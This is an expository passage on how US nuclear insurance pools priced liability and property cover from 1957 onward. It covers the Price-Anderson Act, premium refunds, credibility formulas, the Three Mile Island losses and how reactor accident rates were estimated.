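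Butler regarded most nuclear liability insurance as an extension of cover that companies had sold for years. The pools nevertheless rewrote the terms that determined their maximum loss. An ordinary liability policy had a limit for each accident and paid legal costs on top. The nuclear policy had one limit for all accidents over its whole life, and legal costs counted towards it. Butler's reason for the single limit was that insurers had never managed to define an "accident" precisely, and courts had sometimes found two where the insurer saw one. These terms capped the pools' loss at $60 million, even though they could not estimate how likely a disaster was.

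### The Price-Anderson Act

Sixty million dollars was still far less than the worst-case property damage. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* estimated what might happen if a 500-megawatt (thermal) reactor released its radioactive contents. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory did most of the work, so people usually call it the Brookhaven report. According to Butler's summary, the estimates ranged from no casualties to 3,400 deaths and 43,000 injuries, and from about $500,000 to $7 billion in property damage.

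Companies considering nuclear power told Congress that they would not invest heavily while they faced liability on this scale. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957. A reactor's operator had to show that it could pay claims up to a set amount, which in practice meant buying a policy from the pools. Operators of large power reactors, with a capacity of at least 100 megawatts of electricity, had to carry all the insurance that the private market could offer. The government promised to indemnify the operator, and anyone else who was liable, for up to $500 million more. The Act capped everyone's combined liability for an accident at the sum of the two, which was $560 million for a large reactor. If claims exceeded the cap, a court would divide the money among the claimants.

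The Commission had to decide quickly how much insurance smaller reactors should carry. It divided the pools' $60 million by the 400,000 thermal kilowatts of a large plant and required $150 of cover per kilowatt, with a minimum of $250,000. Most private reactors then running were small research reactors, so their owners needed about as much liability insurance as many people carried on their cars. Butler wrote that the pools might have closed down then if they had not already made a commitment to Congress about the large reactors to come.

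### Bridges, ocean liners and bank loans

The only direct evidence about reactors came from government installations. Their record was very good but short, and the few accidents had mostly happened in operations that private companies did not yet carry out. After the 1957 accident at Windscale in England, the authorities had to pour away milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass, but they did not publish the cost. Butler described setting rates in these conditions as largely "flying by the seat of your pants."

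The pools' rating committees first looked at very valuable property that was very unlikely to be lost, such as the large suspension bridges around New York City and the major ocean liners. Butler reported that they drew nothing conclusive from either. The comparison has two weaknesses. The most a bridge's insurer can lose is the value of the bridge, which it knows, while the damage from a reactor accident depends on the weather and on who lives nearby. Bridges and ships also fail for reasons that have little to do with reactors, so their loss rates would have been poor evidence.

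The committees then asked what an underwriter should charge for putting a large sum at risk, however remote the danger. One guide was the price of the upper layers of excess insurance, which pays only the part of a loss above a high threshold. Another was the stand-by loan, in which a bank promises to lend a customer money if the customer asks for it. The customer pays a fee for the promise, and pays normal interest only on what it actually borrows. Banks told the pools that they charged from 0.25% a year for their best customers to a more usual 0.5%. On $60 million this gives:

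0.25% × $60,000,000 = $150,000 a year

0.5% × $60,000,000 = $300,000 a year

The pools quoted $30,500 to $364,000 a year for $60 million of cover, a rate on line of 0.05% to 0.61%. At these rates, insuring the most expensive reactor cost somewhat more than a typical stand-by loan, and insuring the safest facilities cost much less than the cheapest stand-by loan.

The pools used the fee on a stand-by loan to estimate one part of the premium, the return that investors expect on money they must keep available. The fee gave no information about how often reactors fail. Even as a guide to the expected return it was imperfect, because a bank that lends the money is normally repaid with interest, whereas an insurer that pays a claim is not. The fee should therefore be closer to a minimum than to a fair price for the insurance.

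McClure's 1968 paper, *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance*, also compared the price of nuclear cover with a bank's fee for committing the same sum. The pools' minimum price for some low-hazard risks was then $18,750 for $74 million of cover. McClure gave this as 0.253% of the limit, about the same as a bank's lowest fee, and remarked that insurance was much riskier than lending. The correct figure is 0.025%, so the pools were charging about a tenth of the bank's fee.

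### Rebuilding a $364,000 quotation

For power reactors the pools set a price for the first $1 million of cover and derived everything else from it. They imagined a standard reactor, gave it a price, and scored each real reactor against it on five factors:

- Type: water-cooled, gas-cooled, liquid-metal and other designs might differ in hazard.
- Use: a research reactor that starts and stops often is probably more hazardous than one that runs continuously.
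- Power: the thermal output is a fair measure of how much damage the reactor could do.
- Location: a reactor near a city could harm more people than one in a desert.
- Containment: the outer shell should hold in whatever a foreseeable accident releases.

The pools did not publish the full formula, and Butler admitted it was not refined enough to produce a price in every case. The factors were all reasonable to consider, but the pools had no claims data for estimating how much weight each deserved.

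The price per million then fell in steps. McClure's table of these steps reproduces the highest quotation Butler reported, for a large power reactor due to start operating around 1961. The first million cost $56,000.

| Layer of cover | Price per million, as a share of the first | Price per million | Price of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 100% | $56,000 | $56,000 |
| Next $4 million | 50% | $28,000 | $112,000 |
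| Next $5 million | 20% | $11,200 | $56,000 |
| Next $10 million | 10% | $5,600 | $56,000 |
| Next $20 million | 5% | $2,800 | $56,000 |
| Next $20 million | 2.5% | $1,400 | $28,000 |
| Total: $60 million | | | $364,000 |

Insurers charged only 6.5 times as much for sixty times the cover. Lower rates for higher layers of cover make sense because small accidents should be more common than large ones, and insurers pay nothing on the upper layers until a loss has used up the lower ones. But the percentages came from judgement, and a similar scale may have cost aviation insurers money in the 1930s.

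The pools also set a minimum price per million dollars of coverage, $1,000 for power reactors and $500 for research reactors. The lowest quotation, $30,500, consists almost entirely of such minimums. It matches the price for a low-hazard reactor fuel plant, at $1,000 for the first million and $500 for each of the other 59.

Liability insurers usually charge by payroll, sales or floor area. Butler wrote that too little was known about nuclear risk to use any of these. The pools instead charged a flat sum for each risk, calculated per million dollars of cover, so their exposure base was in effect the amount of cover.

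### Expected loss and the charge for capital

The Brookhaven report's covering letter gave some odds, which allow a rough check on the price. Some of the experts that the Commission consulted thought the chance of a major accident too uncertain to express as a number. Others, with the same doubts, suggested between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per year for each large reactor. If every such accident used up the whole $60 million policy, the pools' expected loss would be:

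$60,000,000 × 1/100,000 = $600 a year

$60,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = $0.06 a year

The quoted premium of $364,000 was about 600 times the larger figure. Some of the premium was for lesser accidents, which the odds did not include, but only a very large accident could reach the last $20 million of the policy. The pools charged $28,000 for that layer, on which the expected loss was at most $200 a year.

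The underwriters may not have believed the estimated odds of an accident. If the price of the top layer had reflected only expected losses, with three-quarters of the premium going to claims, it would have implied a $60 million loss about once every 950 reactor-years. They had good reason for doubt, since estimates of the danger kept changing. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, a 1965 update raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of property damage. A government study in the 1970s then put the risk of a catastrophic accident at about one in a million per reactor per year.

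Judge James McMillan, hearing a challenge to the Price-Anderson Act in 1977, put the risk much higher. *Accidents and Bookies* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977) reports that he found a 2% chance of a major accident over the combined lives of four reactors in the Carolinas. If each ran for 40 years, that is 1 in 8,000 per reactor per year, or an expected annual loss of $7,500 on a $60 million policy. This is only about 2% of the highest premium quoted. On any of these estimates, most of the premium must have been for something other than the expected cost of a major accident.

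In Butler's breakdown, between 67% and 75% of the premium was for claims, depending on the size of the premium. Another 10% went to profit and a long-term catastrophe reserve, 10% to administration and inspections, 3% to taxes, and the rest to commissions. The pools did not intend to keep the claims money if the claims never came.

### The Industry Credit Rating Plan

The pools wanted to build a reserve against a catastrophe, but income tax would have taken a large part of any premium they did not spend. They worked out an arrangement with the tax authorities called the Industry Credit Rating Plan, which put the share of each premium meant for claims into a special fund. After ten years, whatever the fund had not spent on claims and legal costs went back to the policyholders. Because the insurers could never own this money, they paid no tax on it. They kept the interest and paid tax on it.

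The plan applied to the whole industry at once, and customers with and without claims received refunds at the same rate. McClure gave the calculation for 1968, when the pools returned premiums from 1958:

refund = claims money collected for 1958 × (fund now held ÷ claims money collected for 1958–67)

refund = $243,480 × ($11,801,093 ÷ $11,912,200) = $241,209

Policyholders got back 99% of their contribution to the fund, or about 67% of everything they had paid in 1958. If losses had exceeded the fund, policyholders would have owed nothing more, and the insurers would have had to pay the rest.

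The price of the insurance was therefore lower than it looked, and closer to that of the stand-by loan. Suppose the reactor in the $364,000 quotation paid that premium every year, 75% of it went into the fund, and no losses occurred. After ten years the fund would hold $2.73 million of this customer's money. At an assumed interest rate of 4%, the insurers would earn about $109,000 a year on it. Adding the $36,400 a year for profit and the catastrophe reserve gives roughly $146,000, or 0.24% of the $60 million limit, which is very close to a bank's lowest fee. The match is sensitive to the interest rate, and the pools did not present their price this way, but the calculation shows how a premium hundreds of times the expected loss could be a modest return on the capital behind it.

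Critics outside the industry thought the prices were too high, and neither side had many facts. Butler saw another benefit in the plan here, because its refunds would automatically correct the mistake if the critics were right. Credibility methods would have adjusted the next price but would not have returned any money customers had already paid.

Refunds work well for ordinary claims but less well for catastrophes. If the pools needed, say, a thousandth of a catastrophe's cost from each reactor every year, they would end nearly every ten-year period with the money unspent and give it back. McClure reported that some people wanted the fund to grow until it could pay one complete loss, by then $74 million, while the electricity companies disliked having their money tied up for ten years and wanted a smaller fund or quicker refunds.

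### Losses in the first decade

From 1957 to 1967 the pools put almost $12 million into the fund and incurred $112,378 of losses and legal costs, less than 1% of the money set aside to pay them. McClure described only two large claims. One followed a 1964 accident at a Rhode Island fuel plant, where an unexpected nuclear chain reaction killed an employee. The other was a disputed claim that a worker's exposure to radiation had caused a child's disability. The rest were minor spills, mostly in transit.

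McClure nevertheless wrote that it was "simply not known yet" whether premiums as a whole were too high or too low. The pools insured too few reactors to tell. At the end of 1966 they covered seven fairly small power reactors, which would have provided 70 reactor-years without a major accident even if all seven had run for the whole decade. By the 3/n rule, that record is consistent with a major accident rate as high as 4% per reactor per year, thousands of times the Brookhaven odds. Confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 reactor-years without a major accident, or more than 3,000 years for the 95 reactors in today's insurance scheme.

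McClure therefore defended the rates without relying on the claims. The pools had not raised their prices since 1957, and had lowered them somewhat for power reactors, while the cost of injury claims in general had risen by about 63% in a decade. If prices were still too high, the refunds would return the excess.

### Premiums and claims since 1957

The pools later merged and became American Nuclear Insurers, which now writes all US nuclear liability policies. The best account of its results is *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the regulation of reactors from the Atomic Energy Commission. The report lists premiums and refunds for every year up to 2018, and the table shows some of them.

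| Year of premium | Total premium | Set aside for claims | Refunded ten years later | Refund as a share of the set-aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–75 | $74.0 million | $53.7 million | $33.9 million | 63% |
| 1979 | $20.3 million | $15.1 million | $9.1 million | 60% |
| 1989 | $71.1 million | $53.4 million | $11.5 million | 21% |
| 1999 | $36.2 million | $26.7 million | $22.0 million | 82% |
| 2008 | $76.0 million | $57.6 million | $53.2 million | 92% |
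| All years, 1957–2008 | $1,681 million | $1,257 million | $782 million | 62% |

Customers have received back 62% of the money set aside for claims, or about 47% of the premiums they paid for those years. The small refund on 1989 premiums implies that actual and expected claims had taken up most of the fund by 1999. The fund has since recovered. Insurers set aside about $640 million from the premiums of 2009 to 2017, before deducting claims. This exceeded the $450 million limit on a single policy, so the industry had finally collected enough to pay for one complete loss, as some people had wanted in the 1960s.

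By the end of 2018 the insurers had paid about $522 million on 243 reported incidents, or about 21% of the $2.5 billion in premiums they had collected up to 2017. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island accounted for $71 million of the payments. More claims from those years may still come, because radiation illnesses can take decades to appear. In the decade before the report, people were claiming for exposures from as far back as the 1960s.

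Legal and other expenses came to about $371 million, nearly two and a half times what claimants received, and ten class actions accounted for $291 million of it. Most claimants were workers alleging harm from a single exposure, or neighbours alleging harm from routine releases that were within the legal limits. The underwriters had planned for a meltdown, but the typical loss was a long lawsuit about low doses of radiation. Butler had partly expected this, and warned in the 1959 paper that radiation illnesses would be slow to appear and hard to distinguish from ordinary disease. Butler gave this as the reason for counting legal costs towards the limit.

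After six decades of claims, insurers still do not set nuclear rates statistically. Arceneaux and colleagues wrote that underwriting judgement remained the main factor because the industry had too little credible loss experience. Insurers still score each reactor on type, use, size, location and containment, and now also on its operating history. In 2019 the average premium for a single-reactor site was $987,000 for $450 million of cover, a rate on line of 0.22%. The rate was the same in 2025, when the premium was about $1.1 million for $500 million of cover, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. This is a little below the lowest bank fee that the pools considered in the 1950s.

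The insurers' capacity has not kept up with inflation. Arceneaux and colleagues put the original $60 million limit at $546 million in 2019 dollars, so the 2019 limit of $450 million was worth less than the original. Insurers raised it to $500 million in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. Reactor operators have provided nearly all the extra protection since 1957.

### Retrospective premiums

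In 1975 Congress amended the Act to add a second layer of cover, funded by the operators of large reactors. If an accident used up the insurance at one plant, operators would owe an equal share of the remaining damage for each large reactor they ran, initially up to $5 million per reactor. The law calls these payments retrospective premiums because operators pay them only after an accident. The Environmental Law Reporter calculated that the scheme could raise $315 million from the 63 reactors operating in 1977.

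The government's indemnity shrank as the private total grew. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, which brought the total to the original cap of $560 million:

$160 million of insurance + 80 × $5 million = $560 million

After that, large operating reactors effectively had no indemnity, although small reactors and some other facilities still have it. Congress later increased the operators' share and linked it to inflation. The table shows how the total, which is also the cap on liability, has grown. The figures for 2020 and 2025 include a 5% surcharge that operators would owe if the money ran short.

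| Date | Insurance at the plant | Maximum from each reactor | Reactors in the scheme | Government indemnity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | None | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $5 million | 80 | None | $560 million |
| 2020 | $450 million | $137.6 million | 94 | None | $13.4 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | $165.9 million | 95 | None | $16.3 billion |

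The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the second layer as a form of self-insurance by the nuclear industry. This arrangement avoids most of the pricing problem because nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster in advance and no insurer has to hold $15 billion in reserve. That is part of the scheme's appeal to people designing cover for frontier AI. In 2019 each reactor paid only $30,000 a year towards the second layer, to cover administration and the risk that American Nuclear Insurers would have to advance up to $30 million if some operators failed to pay.

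The scheme relies instead on operators being able to pay after an accident. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, operators owe at most $24.7 million a year per reactor for one accident, so the operators of the 95 reactors could together pay about $2.3 billion a year and would need more than six years to pay in full. The total also falls by about $166 million whenever a reactor leaves the scheme. The shared layer has an accumulation problem of its own, because after an accident the authorities could order similar reactors to close for safety checks, which could leave operators short of money when their payments are due.

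### Is the cap a subsidy?

McClure, whose paper was broadly favourable to the Act, called the government indemnity "in effect a subsidy" because the government charged very little for it. The indemnity no longer applies to large reactors, but the cap on liability still does. Operators do not have to pay for or insure against damage above the cap, so the public carries part of the risk of producing nuclear power.

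Judge McMillan accepted a version of this argument in 1977. He held that the Act was unconstitutional, partly because it gave the benefits of nuclear power to society as a whole and left the cost of an accident with the people who lived near the plant. He also found that the reactors would not have been built without the Act. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1978 and upheld the cap, but it ruled on whether Congress could limit liability, not on how much the limit was worth.

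A rough estimate of that value depends on the size and probability of an accident that would exceed the cap. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan at more than $200 billion. If an accident of that size happened in the United States, about $184 billion would be above today's cap. The expected cost of this excess, for each reactor, would be:

- at 1 in a million per year: $184,000 a year
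- at 1 in 100,000 per year: $1.84 million a year

The second figure is larger than the $1.1 million that an operator with one reactor pays for its insurance. Both may be too high. The Fukushima total includes items such as replacement electricity and damage to reputation, and victims could not have claimed for all of these. American regulators have also required extra safety measures since 2011. But an insurer would also charge for capital. At the pools' 1959 minimum rate for power reactors, $1,000 per million dollars of cover, insuring $184 billion would cost $184 million a year. No insurer could sell that much cover, so this is not a market price. But it shows that an estimate of the subsidy can change by a factor of 100 or more depending on whether it includes only expected losses or also the cost of the capital held to pay them.

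Defenders of the Act reply that it has cost the public almost nothing. Arceneaux and colleagues described the cost as negligible, since private insurance has covered every claim so far and the federal indemnity for large reactors ended in 1982. That is true of past spending, but a record without a major disaster is weak evidence of what covering one would cost.

Another reply, made in U.S. *Senate Report 109-99*, is that in exchange for the cap, operators must carry all the insurance available and contribute to the cost of accidents at other companies' plants. Since 1966 the government has also been able to require them to give up most legal defences after a serious accident, so that victims do not have to prove negligence. McMillan thought this concession was worth little, because courts would probably have held operators strictly liable anyway. Insurers add that without the cap, every supplier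 would want its own policy, leaving less insurance for the plant itself.

It is also unclear how much more victims would receive if the United States removed the cap, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Japan set no upper limit on what Fukushima's owner, TEPCO, had to pay, but the government still had to support the company with up to 5 trillion yen (about $60 billion) in bonds, and other Japanese nuclear operators contributed. Neither TEPCO nor its insurers had collected premiums in advance for a loss of that size.

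## Nuclear property: large fires as a guide, and the test at Three Mile Island

A reactor's owner also needs insurance for the reactor itself. In 1956 shareholder-owned insurers formed a separate pool for this property cover, while the mutual companies' pool sold both property and liability policies. The property insurers had more evidence, because fire insurers had long experience of rating factories, and small fires and broken turbines at nuclear plants soon produced claims. But nobody had a record of very large nuclear losses, so in 1972 a group of actuaries looked at very large fires instead. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania gave them a real loss to compare with their assumptions.

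### A fire rate with a nuclear loading

A property policy pays the plant's owner, while a liability policy pays people outside the plant. The pools tied the property limit to the value of the plant and included only limited cover for decontamination. They at first offered up to $60 million of property cover on top of $60 million of liability cover, so one accident could cost them $120 million.

The liability policy covered only nuclear hazards, but the property policy covered all causes of damage except those it excluded. According to McClure's 1968 review, the pools had considered leaving fire and other ordinary perils to ordinary insurers, but decided against it because, after an explosion at a reactor, it might be very hard to tell whether the explosion had caused the nuclear damage or the other way round. The property policy's exclusions included gradual contamination, which happens at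 every nuclear site, and contamination from outside the premises. The pools also refused to insure reactor owners against lost income while a plant was shut.

Because the policy covered fire, the pools could borrow the exposure base and part of the price from fire insurance. They charged per $100 of cover, as fire insurers did. The local fire rating bureau suggested a fire rate, much as it would for any well-protected factory. The pools then added charges for boilers and machinery, for miscellaneous risks and for the nuclear hazard. McClure gave two examples, which leave out the boiler and machinery charge.

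| Part of the rate, per $100 of cover | Fuel fabrication plant | Power reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and related perils | $0.042 | $0.044 |
| Nuclear hazard | $0.060 | $0.289 |
| Miscellaneous risks | $0.015 | $0.015 |
| Total | $0.117 | $0.348 |

The fire rates are almost the same, and the nuclear charge accounts for nearly all the difference. Insuring the reactor for $53 million cost about $184,000 a year, of which $153,000 was for the nuclear hazard. The pools calculated the nuclear charge by scoring the reactor's type, use, power and containment. The liability pools also scored location, which matters much more to a plant's neighbours than to its owner.

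The nuclear charge implies a rough accident frequency. In the early 1970s about a third of the property premium went to expenses and profit, which would leave $0.19 of the $0.289 for losses. If the pools had expected only total losses, that would have covered about one every 520 reactor-years. They also expected smaller nuclear losses, so the charge implies that total losses would be somewhat rarer.

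### Why the pools reviewed their rates

Most early claims had nothing to do with radiation. McClure listed small fires, burnt-out transformers, failed turbine blades and ruptured pressure lines. Two claims came from reactors whose cores had briefly overheated, one at Waltz Mills, Pennsylvania, that cost about $1 million and one at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, that cost nearly $2 million. Two other nuclear losses, at a fuel plant in West Valley, New York, cost over $550,000 together. In 1968 the loss ratio, including the cost of settling claims, was about 55 percent.

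The pools' results then improved. McClure reported in *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance* (1972) that by the end of 1971 they had earned about $47 million in premiums and incurred nearly $15 million of losses, a loss ratio of about 32%. They had clearly made a substantial profit, and an ordinary insurer with these results would expect pressure to cut its rates.

The pools opposed any cut because they were now writing many policies with limits of $100 million. A total loss on one of them would cost more than twice everything the pools had earned in thirteen years, and almost nine times their current annual premium of $11.5 million. The largest loss so far had been about $3.5 million. The liability pools could answer complaints about their prices with refunds ten years later, but the refund plan did not apply to property policies. Late in 1971 the property insurers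 asked their rating bureau for a study, and it appointed five actuaries. Their immediate task was to make rates respond to claims without letting a run of good years remove the charge for a catastrophe from the premium.

### Splitting losses at $5 million

The actuaries counted the first $5 million of each loss as "normal" and anything above that as "excess," so a $25 million accident would be $5 million of normal loss and $20 million of excess. McClure called the $5 million boundary arbitrary. The pools had plenty of experience with losses below it but none with losses above it.

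The actuaries then had to divide the money for losses among the parts. McClure wrote that "there is no body of large nuclear property losses", so they examined how large fire losses were distributed by size. Like a reactor accident, a big fire can destroy an expensive industrial site in a short time. The fire data indicated that losses between $5 million and $100 million should get considerably less than 50% of the total.

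The engineers and underwriters objected to using that figure. After a fire, the owner can clear the site and rebuild, but radioactive contamination can make undamaged equipment unusable and every repair slow and expensive, so a nuclear accident is more likely to become a catastrophe. The group settled on an equal split. The actuaries started from the fire record and used judgement to raise the figure, because they could describe this difference but could not measure it.

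Expenses and profit took 33.6% of the premium, which left an expected loss ratio of 66.4%, or 33.2% for each part. The plan multiplied every policy's standard rate by the same factor:

factor = [A<sub>n</sub> + Z × A<sub>e</sub> + (1 − Z) × E<sub>e</sub>] / E<sub>t</sub>

Here A<sub>n</sub> is the actual loss ratio for normal losses over the last ten years, and A<sub>e</sub> is the actual loss ratio for excess losses over the last twenty years, or since 1959 until twenty years had passed. E<sub>e</sub> is the expected excess loss ratio (0.332) and E<sub>t</sub> the expected total (0.664). Actual normal losses count in full, but actual excess losses count only in proportion to their credibility, Z. The remaining weight on excess losses goes to the original guess, E<sub>e</sub>.

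The actuaries based Z on the premium earned over the twenty-year period, P:

Z = P / (P + K), with K = $500 million

This is the general credibility formula with premium in place of the number of observations. The actuaries had no data from which to calculate K. They wanted a substantial volume of premium before giving the excess record half the weight, so they set K at $500 million, the premium they expected the pools to have earned by about 1982. They rounded Z to steps of 0.05 and stopped the table at 0.50.

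McClure's sample calculation assumes $15 million of normal losses on $45 million of premium over ten years, which gives A<sub>n</sub> = 0.333. There are no excess losses on $48 million of premium over the longer period, so A<sub>e</sub> = 0. The formula gives Z = 48/548, or 0.088, which the table rounds to 0.10:

factor = [0.333 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.90 × 0.332] / 0.664 = 0.951

Every customer would therefore get a credit of 4.9%. The pools' actual record produced a credit of 7.7% for 1972.

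### How slowly the formula would react

McClure also tested some bad years, assuming $15 million of premium for 1972 and, in all but the last case, normal losses at the expected level.

| Losses in 1972 | Effect on the standard rate |
|---|---|
| One loss of $25 million | 0.2% credit |
| One loss of $50 million | 6.0% increase |
| $12 million of losses, none above $5 million | 12.7% increase |

A $25 million accident, which McClure called "thoroughly catastrophic" for the pools, would have left rates slightly below standard. The $20 million counted as excess loss would have been about a third of all premium earned by then, roughly what the plan had already allowed for excess losses. A $50 million accident would have raised rates by 6%. On $15 million of annual premium, that increase would bring in $900,000 a year, so the pools would need about 55 years to recover the loss. A series of moderate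 losses totalling $12 million would have raised rates twice as much as the $50 million accident.

McClure presented this stability as an advantage, because one disaster is weak evidence of how often disasters happen and customers would object if their rates doubled after somebody else's accident. But the low credibility given to loss experience also meant that, in the early years, 90% of the excess charge would come from the equal split the group had chosen by judgement.

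The formula would also gradually weaken that charge if no large losses occurred, because Z would rise as premium accumulated and their absence would count for more. McClure calculated that if normal losses stayed around 30% of premium, the credit would reach about 16% in 1975 and over 30% in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident (28 March). The pools would then have been charging their lowest rates after the longest quiet period, although such a period is weak evidence about an event that might happen once in several hundred or several thousand reactor-years.

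### What Three Mile Island cost

The accident happened in the plant's second reactor, which had been in commercial service for only three months. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency water supply. About half the core melted. The steel vessel around the core held, and the containment building kept in most of the radioactivity.

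At the Pennsylvania House of Representatives' *Three Mile Island Hearing* (September 1979), the state's insurance commissioner, Harvey Bartle, testified that the nuclear insurers were providing $300 million of cover for the damaged reactor and other property on the site. *Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), put decontamination and repair at $500 million to $600 million, enough to exhaust the policy. In 1981 GAO found that insurance had paid nearly all the clean-up costs up to that point. The clean-up eventually cost about $1 billion, so the insurance covered less than a third of it. The reactor never ran again, and by 1999 the operator had removed more than 99% of its fuel, according to the NRC (1999).

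In 1972 McClure reported that a complete meltdown would probably cost the pools $30 million if no radioactivity escaped the reactor vessel, and that contamination of other equipment would quickly make the loss much larger. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island cost them ten times as much. Prices had roughly doubled by then, and the plant was larger than those of the 1960s, but most of the difference came from contamination. The engineers were right to doubt that past fires were a good guide to contamination losses, though they underestimated the cost.

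A rough calculation suggests how far the equal split fell short. If the pools had earned the $500 million that McClure expected them to reach by about 1982, the plan would have provided 33.2% of it, or $166 million, for excess losses since 1959. The excess part of one $300 million loss is $295 million. On the same assumptions, with normal losses at 30% of premium and Z at 0.50, the accident would have moved the rating factor from 0.70 to 1.15, an increase of about 63%. The formula, until then slow to react, would have taken back several years of credits at once, after the money had gone to the customers.

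Losses outside the plant were smaller. The liability insurers opened an emergency office within days and advanced money to families with young children and to pregnant women, whom the governor had advised to leave the area. Payments ranged from $10 a day for a child staying with relatives to $90 a day for a family of three in a motel. By 10 August 1979 the insurers had paid 3,751 claims for relocation and lost wages, totaling $1,298,324, or about $350 each.

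Lawsuits cost far more. At the hearing Richard Schmaltz, a lawyer for the Hartford insurance company, said the liability pools had about $73 million in reserve and expected the claims to require far less. The last litigation ended in 2003. The NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total for claims and legal costs at about $71 million, nearly all of that reserve but less than a quarter of the property insurance on the site. Congress had designed the Price-Anderson Act around damage to the public, but in this accident damage to the owner's plant was by far the larger insured loss.

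### Capacity after the accident

The liability pools had planned to raise their limit from $140 million to $160 million in 1979, but after the accident they refused to do so at Three Mile Island. Dircks, the NRC's senior staff official, wrote in *Financial Protection for TMI Units 1 and 2* (1981) that they mainly wanted to keep their possible payments for the March accident to $140 million. The owner's broker could not find the other $20 million elsewhere. The pools later offered it without special conditions for the undamaged reactor, but for the damaged one it would apply only if the NRC formally declared a new accident "extraordinary". Their reluctance concerned a reactor that could not operate, so it had more to do with limiting claims they already faced than with a new estimate of how often reactors fail.

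In GAO's *Analysis of the Price-Anderson Act* (1980), representatives of the liability pools said that the amount of cover depended on how much each member company was willing to commit, and that nuclear power still had no actuarial basis after the accident at Three Mile Island. They said higher premiums would not attract more capacity because the companies preferred investments with better-known odds and better profits.

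The accident also exposed two gaps in the property cover. The limit was too low for the clean-up, and the policy did not pay for electricity the owner had to buy from other companies while its plant was shut. GAO said that buying this power had brought the owner close to a financial crisis. The NRC responded to the first gap by requiring every reactor site to carry property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion, to pay for stabilising and decontaminating the plant after an accident. The electricity companies responded to both gaps by insuring one another.

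### The utilities' mutual insurer

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual company owned by the utilities it insures. According to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings*, NEIL began in 1980 by selling cover for accidental outages and property cover above the limits then available. It later absorbed Nuclear Mutual Limited and is now the only provider of the property insurance that the NRC requires.

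STP Nuclear Operating Company's *Nuclear Insurance Protection* (2002), a filing to the NRC, describes the mutual's cover for the two reactors of the South Texas Project from October 2001. Three policies together provided $2.75 billion. The first $500 million cost $1,323,600, a rate on line of 0.26%, and the owners bore the first $1 million of damage at each reactor. The rate for McClure's 1968 reactor was 0.35% before the charge for boilers and machinery. The two rates are close for prices set a generation apart, though they are not fully comparable, because the Texas policy paid only the first part of a possible loss and its deductible was twenty times larger.

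The Texas owners could also owe more than the stated premium. If the mutual ran short after a loss, it could call on them for up to another $6,618,000, five times the premium. If each of the roughly 65 nuclear sites then in the United States had owed a similar amount, the calls would have raised about $430 million, enough to cover most of one full policy. Members pay much of the cost of a disaster after it happens, as with the second layer of cover under the Price-Anderson Act.

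Two clauses fill gaps in the older policies. If the expected cost of protecting the public after an accident exceeds $100 million, the policy generally pays that cost before it pays for repairs to the plant. If one flood, earthquake or volcanic eruption damages several members' plants, the plants share a single payout, capped at the largest of their individual limits. This cap limits the mutual's combined loss without requiring it to estimate how likely such an event is. A.M. Best noted that the company still relies on one market and two main products, so it cannot offset a bad year for reactors with profits from other business.

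### Engineering odds

Engineers had meanwhile found a way to estimate accident rates without a record of accidents. In 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, prepared by a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, estimated the chance that each safety system would then fail, and multiplied the probabilities along each sequence of failures. For example, if a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, that sequence melts the core once in 100,000 years. Adding the rates for all the sequences gives the total accident rate.

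The Reactor Safety Study used many reference classes instead of one. There was no record of reactor meltdowns, but there were records of failures in pumps, valves and switches, some of them from other industries. The study used these to estimate about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The method can miss paths to a meltdown that nobody thought of, and multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the analyst has allowed for one cause disabling several systems at once. A review group told the NRC in 1978 that the study had understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

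By then, American power reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. The study was more accurate about the type of accident, having found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. The underwriters' nuclear charge of 1968, which could have paid for a total loss about every 520 reactor-years, looked closer to the truth in 1979 than the engineers' odds did. Later experience has been more consistent with the engineers' odds.

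### Which accidents count

Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, about a quarter of them in the United States. Three accidents have melted the core of a large power reactor, at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl in 1986, and at Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down after one tsunami. The table gives approximate rates for several possible reference classes.

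| Reference class | Reactor-years | Core melts | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | 5,000 | 1 | 1 in 5,000 |
| US reactors since Three Mile Island | 4,500 | 0 | Below 1 in 1,500 (3/n rule) |
| All reactors, counting accidents | 20,000 | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| All reactors, counting melted cores | 20,000 | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| All reactors except Chernobyl's type, counting accidents | 19,300 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |

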